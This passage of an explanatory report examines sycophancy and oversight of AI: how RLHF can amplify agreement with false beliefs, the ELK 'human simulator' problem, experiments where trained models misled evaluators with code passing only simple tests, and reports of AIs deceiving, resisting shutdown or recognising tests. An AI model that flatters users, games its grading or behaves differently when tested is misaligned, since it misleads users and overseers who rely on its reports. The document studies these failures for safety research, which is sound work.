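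They compare ChatGPT to a man called John, who says it is bad to flatter people on the edge of psychosis but keeps doing it to his friends. It would be unwise to give John a lot of power, even if he helps many other people and his friends might have become ill anyway. Doctors do report additional causes, as in *You're Not Crazy*, a clinical case report whose patient had been taking prescription stimulants and sleeping little when a chatbot encouraged her delusions. Such causes make it harder to say how much harm the chatbot caused, but they don't excuse what it wrote.

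The example is good evidence against the idea that understanding shows benevolence, because the chatbot could state the right principle and still repeatedly act against it. But it may have failed to notice that the principle applied, just as a doctor who can list the symptoms of a stroke may still miss a stroke in a patient. In one case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a man escaped his delusion partly by asking a second chatbot, which immediately recognized that the first one's claims were baseless. When journalists tested the second chatbot in a longer conversation, it too was drawn into a delusion. Researchers could stop such a conversation halfway and ask the same chatbot whether the user seems to be in danger. If it said yes and then went back to encouraging the delusion, ignorance would be a much less likely explanation.

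The example is weaker evidence about whether understanding helps with training. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it reported that flattering or overly agreeable replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke them. Another investigation with almost the same title, *AI Induced Psychosis*, found that AI models differ in how they respond to delusional users. So training can apparently change this behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expected companies to reduce the problem, but predicted that this would hide the symptom and leave the cause in place.

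Carlsmith objects that people worried about AI often count strange behaviour as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that it is easier. If a chatbot's failures should make us more worried, finding fewer than we expected should make us somewhat less worried.

### Evidence that could change minds

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but he thinks it more plausible that its good behaviour will carry over to new situations, as we would expect of a person. This goes further than his argument about value identification, because it treats good behaviour as evidence that GPT-4 already has benevolence or something like it. He also argues that judging an action is usually easier than coming up with it, so people should be able to correct an AI slightly smarter than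 themselves.

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, asked the pessimists in the discussion of Barnett's essay how they could know that a language model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. One commenter gave the example of a user asking for the recipe for a dangerous chemical. The model's first word, "Here" or "Sorry", mostly settles whether it will help. The model must make that decision in the single round of computation that produces the word, and the commenter thought this left too little room for anything like human motives. This argument is weaker for newer models, which often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

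A different commenter granted that current models care about people's preferences, but not robustly. This person would become more optimistic if developers could build a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without separate filters. Carlsmith proposes training AIs on one range of situations and testing them on another. For example, developers could train a chatbot to put users first when it advises them on insurance, then see whether it does the same with loans when this costs the company money. Good results would be evidence that training had turned the chatbot's knowledge into a motive, but they would probably not satisfy Soares, who expects a highly capable AI to recognise when a choice is only a test.

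Evidence from inside the model could help with this. Chen and colleagues changed a chatbot's answers by altering its internal representation of the user. Researchers could try something similar with whatever represents the harm a loan would do to her. If the chatbot's recommendation stayed the same, its knowledge of the harm probably played no part in the choice. If the recommendation changed, they would need to check how, because an exploitative chatbot might use the same knowledge to pick a loan that hurts her. A benevolent one should become less likely to recommend a loan as its estimate of the harm rises, even if the company would profit.

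Optimists should become more worried if AIs that clearly recognise a harm cause it anyway in pursuit of goals nobody intended, especially if this happens more often as AIs become more capable. Carlsmith notes that AIs have already deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly for reasons a human can recognise, such as finishing a task or trying to be helpful. When he wrote, he had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI doing either for a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

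## Oversight by people whom the system understands

If the woman trusts her chatbot too much, she may end up with a bad loan. If an overseer (someone who evaluates, approves or corrects an AI system's behaviour) makes the same mistake, it can affect every user. Developers train systems on overseers' judgements, so training can reward a system for predicting what overseers will approve, even when they approve the wrong thing.

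### How approval becomes behaviour

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simple version has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes two replies to the same message.
2. A rater chooses the better one.
3. After collecting many such choices, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. It gives every reply a score.
4. Developers adjust the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring replies more often.

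At the second step, a true reply and a reply fitted to the rater's beliefs can earn the same reward. Suppose a user asks whether a loan with lower monthly payments is cheaper. A rater who knows that spreading payments over more years usually costs more in total will choose the reply that explains this. The chatbot gets the same reward whether it worked out the cost of the loan or what the rater believes. A rater who wrongly thinks that lower payments always mean a cheaper loan will reject the true reply. A chatbot that predicted raters' beliefs perfectly would therefore earn as much reward as a truthful one when raters were right, and more when they were wrong.

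Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can magnify a small bias. Suppose raters face a reply that agrees with a user's false belief and another that corrects it, and they choose the first 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. In the usual kind of reward model, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of these odds, here about 0.41. In an idealised version of the fourth step:

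odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before × e^(β × score gap)

The number β measures how hard training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. With a gap of 0.41, each unit of β multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the chatbot agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training, the results would be as follows (assuming that all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies another):

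| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreement with false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 46% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65% |

Raters who mildly prefer agreement could produce a chatbot that agrees with most false beliefs. If they instead chose the correction 60% of the time, the same training with β at 5 would cut the chatbot's agreement from 20% to about 3%.

To test whether real reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This selection made the chatbot agree with users' mistakes more often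 on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less often on the others.

### Telling the truth or predicting the rater

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on advanced AI safety, has studied systems that can work out things their overseers can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the owners approve plans whose predicted pictures look good. Some plans would lead to a picture of a safe diamond even though the real one had gone. To predict that picture, the AI must in some sense have worked out what happened to the diamond. The owners want to ask the AI about this latent knowledge.

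They could train part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple cases in which people can be confident of the answer. This could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. If the video is misleading in a way that people can't detect, only the direct translator will answer correctly.

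As long as people label the simple cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* likens the choice between them to a coin toss. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If an overseer labels 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong, a perfect direct translator will match 980 of her labels, and a perfect human simulator will match all 1,000. Judging by her own labels, she would think the human simulator more accurate, even though it is wrong about the diamond in the 20 cases she mislabelled.

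Both reporters need a model of the overseer. The direct translator has to know what she means by "the diamond is in the room" before it can answer in her terms. So if she finds that a system understands her well, she still can't tell which kind of reporter she has.

Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce a human simulator or a reporter that answers honestly. They think honest answers are plausible because the AI has already worked out the facts. But they wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, and this one might not.

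### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sycophancy is agreement that pleases the user when the situation calls for a correction. People often blame it on raters who like being told they are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three large datasets of human choices between chatbot replies. An AI judge rated each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

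In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, and agreeing is good advice in those cases.

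The collections differed more when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and Anthropic's raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who rate replies to their own messages will reward agreement more, because they may share the misconception in the message. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users, whereas Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests. The results fit the conjecture but don't confirm it, because the collections differ in too many other ways.

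### Agreement from a chatbot that knows you

Giving a chatbot information about its user can make it more sycophantic without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to get a chatbot to agree with a particular imaginary person's doubtful claim. They tested the models with and without personal information and measured how often they agreed when they shouldn't have.

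| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of this user | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with this user | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths and science | +2.4 |
| A long conversation with personal content but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A profile of someone else | Little change |
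| A long conversation about maths and science | −1.5 |

Without personal information, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average, so the profile increased the rate by nearly a third. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the people were imaginary and the messages were meant to provoke agreement, these figures don't measure how often models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

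For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 American students, who asked about 90 everyday questions each on average. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this history. Adding a memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to give overly agreeable advice, Claude Sonnet 4 33% more likely and GPT 4.1 Mini 16% more likely. It made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

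Two of these models also wrote explanations of political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. A student's history made the explanations closer to the student's views only if the model had inferred those views correctly. The mirroring here therefore depended on an accurate model of the person. An overseer whom a system models accurately should give its agreement less weight as evidence that she is right.

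People seem to do the opposite. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, randomly assigning them one that endorsed their actions or one that didn't. After eight rounds of conversation, people with the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more, both to perform well and to act morally. An experiment in which 804 people read a reply to an invented conflict gave similar results.

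Moral trust is closer to a belief in goodwill than most of what the trials of personalised chatbots measured. But Cheng and colleagues' chatbot gained moral trust by taking the participant's side, not by describing them accurately. User profiles can make chatbots more agreeable, and agreeable chatbots gain moral trust, but no experiment has yet tested both steps in the same people.

### Errors that raters miss

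Raters may also approve a wrong answer because they can't find the error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training makes errors harder to find. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from a model before or after the training.

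| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by a model of how people judge such arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, rewarded by a model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the answers hardly became more correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

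The reward in the programming task was a simple model of the evaluators, who in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The trained model learned, without being told to mislead anyone, to write programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators devised.

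These models were much weaker than current ones, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors. The models also had no information about individual evaluators, only a reward that reflected what evaluators tend to approve.

Predicting one particular rater is harder. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), language models saw a few of a rater's past judgements and predicted others. They were right 49.0% of the time on harmlessness and 52.7% on helpfulness. Always guessing the rater's most common answer would have been right 50.2% and 46.4% of the time, respectively. Using the majority verdict of three raters, including that rater, would have been right nearly 80% of the time on both. So at present, a system can apparently gain more from learning what raters have in common than from studying one of them.

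Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and co-wrote the report about the diamond, warned in November 2026 that AI models are learning to game their grading. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". On this account, training gives AI an incentive to score highly and doesn't teach it to help people. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lecture, said that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended. The three-year forecast is Christiano's own judgement. Wen and colleagues' experiment can't support that forecast, but it does show on a small scale that scores can rise while the work gets no better.

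### Do professional evaluators see goodwill?

No published study seems to have tested whether professional evaluators attribute goodwill to AI systems that understand them. Any conclusion about this has to be extrapolated from findings about ordinary users or from research on how carefully people check AI's work.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that people who audit AI systems tried AI tools for the job and wanted to know whether the tools reflected current methods of attack, why they produced particular tests and how reliably they detected failures. These doubts were about the tools' ability, so we can't infer from them what the auditors would think of the motives of a system that understood them.

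Experts can also notice an error and let it stand. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of the output of an AI judge of teaching videos, then had experts check the output. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct outputs. If 10% of outputs are wrong and an expert with this record doesn't object to one, the chance that it is wrong falls only to about 6.5%. The experts also seldom changed their own ratings in response to the AI, revising 21% when it was wrong and 17% when it was right.

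Liking AI may make people less careful. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 online workers checked carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had been more favourable to AI in an earlier survey missed more errors than sceptics did. Bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference. People also accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. The researchers didn't assign people's attitudes at random, so other differences between enthusiasts and sceptics may explain part of the result. If the pattern applies to overseers, one who comes to feel that a system is on her side may check it less thoroughly without deciding to.

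Expertise may not prevent this mistake. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people who rated their knowledge of AI more highly reported slightly more trust in it, though people who call themselves experts aren't necessarily professional evaluators. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy affected people with very different personalities and attitudes to AI. But personalisation didn't make the chatbot seem kinder in Google DeepMind's five-day trial, so overseers might not see goodwill in a system just because it knows them. Overseers might still be more vulnerable than the trial's participants, because they may work with a system for months and it may have learned from their approval.

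### What overseers gain from being understood

A system with no model of its overseer would be hard to supervise. It would take instructions too literally, explain itself in terms she couldn't follow and ask about things she had already settled. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, gave a mathematical account of how an AI should learn what someone wants. Researchers now usually call this model an assistance game.

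In an assistance game, a person and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The AI starts with a range of possibilities and learns from what the person does. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the AI learns, so nobody has to program either behavior as a separate goal.

The same reasoning can tell an AI when to ask a question. Suppose an overseer wants a summary of some safety tests, and the AI is 60% sure that she wants every failure listed and not just the serious ones. Producing the right summary is worth 10 to both of them, the wrong one costs 20, and asking her costs 1. Going with its best guess has an expected value of

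0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. After months of working with her, the AI might be 98% sure. Guessing is then worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4, and it can stop bothering her. But its confidence has to be justified. If it is really right only 90% of the time, guessing is worth 7, and it has stopped asking too soon.

The overseer also benefits from knowing what the AI believes about her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that those beliefs may affect what the AI does next, so a person should consider them when deciding how to act. If she can see that the AI expects her to want only the serious failures, she can correct it before it writes anything. A display like Chen and colleagues' dashboard could help her see this.

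Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled them up to an environment like the building game Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both the person and the assistant to learn to play nearly as well as possible.

All of this research assumes that the AI's reward is the person's own. In effect, it starts with a benevolent AI and derives how that AI should use its knowledge. If the AI's reward were the overseer's approval instead, the same knowledge would help it write the summary she would like best, even if she needed a different one. Assistance games show why a benevolent system would want to understand its overseer, but not how to build such a system, which is the subject of the dispute over human values.

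Real systems also serve several parties at once, such as users, the company and regulators. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) shows that people with different aims may then have a reason to misrepresent what they want. A system that gave its overseer exactly what she wanted might still serve its users badly.

### Checking results

The most direct safeguard is to check the results of a system's work instead of relying on a rater's impression of it. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the full set of tests exposed faulty programs that evaluators had approved. In the loan example, a company could compare the total cost of each loan its chatbot recommends with that of the cheapest loan available to the customer. The chatbot can't improve this result by predicting what a rater thinks about loans.

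Much of what people ask chatbots has no such test, or only one that takes years. Instruments can also mislead, like the camera that makes the diamond look safe. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but don't think these are enough against a very capable system. They consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors just to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's more recent view that better graders and fixes for faulty rewards should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

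Overseers can also look for cases where the answer that pleases the user differs from the correct one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends having users with opposite views ask a system the same question, and measuring its agreement with them separately from its correctness. If a chatbot tells someone who favours the company's loan that it is the cheapest, and tells someone who favours a competitor's loan that the competitor's is cheapest, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which.

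The equivalent test for motives is a case in which the best advice would cost the company money, though passing means less if the system expects the test. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware of a test and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

### Choosing the evaluators

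Developers could withhold information about raters from the system. This should reduce any sycophancy that depends on knowing the individual, since a stranger's profile made little difference in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. They suggest that chatbots might also omit the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction. But the system would then lack information that could have made its answers more useful.

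Anonymity does not protect against mistakes that most raters make. Suppose three raters judge each reply and the majority decides. If each is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 10.4% of the time. If all three share the same misconceptions, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time, and a system can learn those misconceptions without information identifying the raters. The models that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no information about who those evaluators were.

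Using several raters is still worthwhile because individual verdicts vary so much. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, human raters agreed with one another much less than an AI judge agreed with their consensus. A single rater may also be inconsistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to check whether changes in a rater's state during a session distort the labels.

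If an AI judge replaces the raters, its instructions can reintroduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write grading rules for 20 admirable qualities. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views, and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers trained a small chatbot on each set of rules, and again on rules that favoured the opposite quality. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% after training for the admirable qualities and 36.9% after training for their opposites. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen ones gave mixed results.

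Outside evaluators address a different problem, which is that a company's own staff may want its product to pass. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists what an evaluation should disclose about its auditors, including their expertise, how the company chose them, what they could examine and whether it had paid them before. Readers can use these details to judge whether the auditors were free to report a bad result. But a fluent wrong answer can convince an independent auditor as easily as it convinces an employee, and the auditor may have less time and less access to the system.

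### Looking inside the system

Researchers could in principle inspect a system's internal workings instead of relying on a rater's impression. They could alter a chatbot's internal representation of what its overseer believes, much as Chen and colleagues did with users' characteristics, while keeping the facts the same. If the answer changed from "this loan is expensive" to "this loan is cheap", the chatbot was probably tailoring it to the overseer's beliefs.

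Existing detectors don't yet do this reliably. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs written by a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The probe did no better than chance on errors that emerged from ordinary training. A detector that works on deliberately trained misbehaviour may have learned to recognise the effects of that training rather than misbehaviour in general.

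Training a system to reveal what it has worked out is also difficult. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews proposals for favouring the direct translator over the human simulator. One proposal would reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, assuming that a human simulator's answers would vary too little. The reviewers replied that a human simulator could earn this reward just by adding randomness to its answers.

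Researchers need confirmed examples of unintended errors to check whether a detector works. Wen and colleagues had these because they could run the full set of tests on each program. For advice about a loan, someone would first have to work out what the loan really cost.
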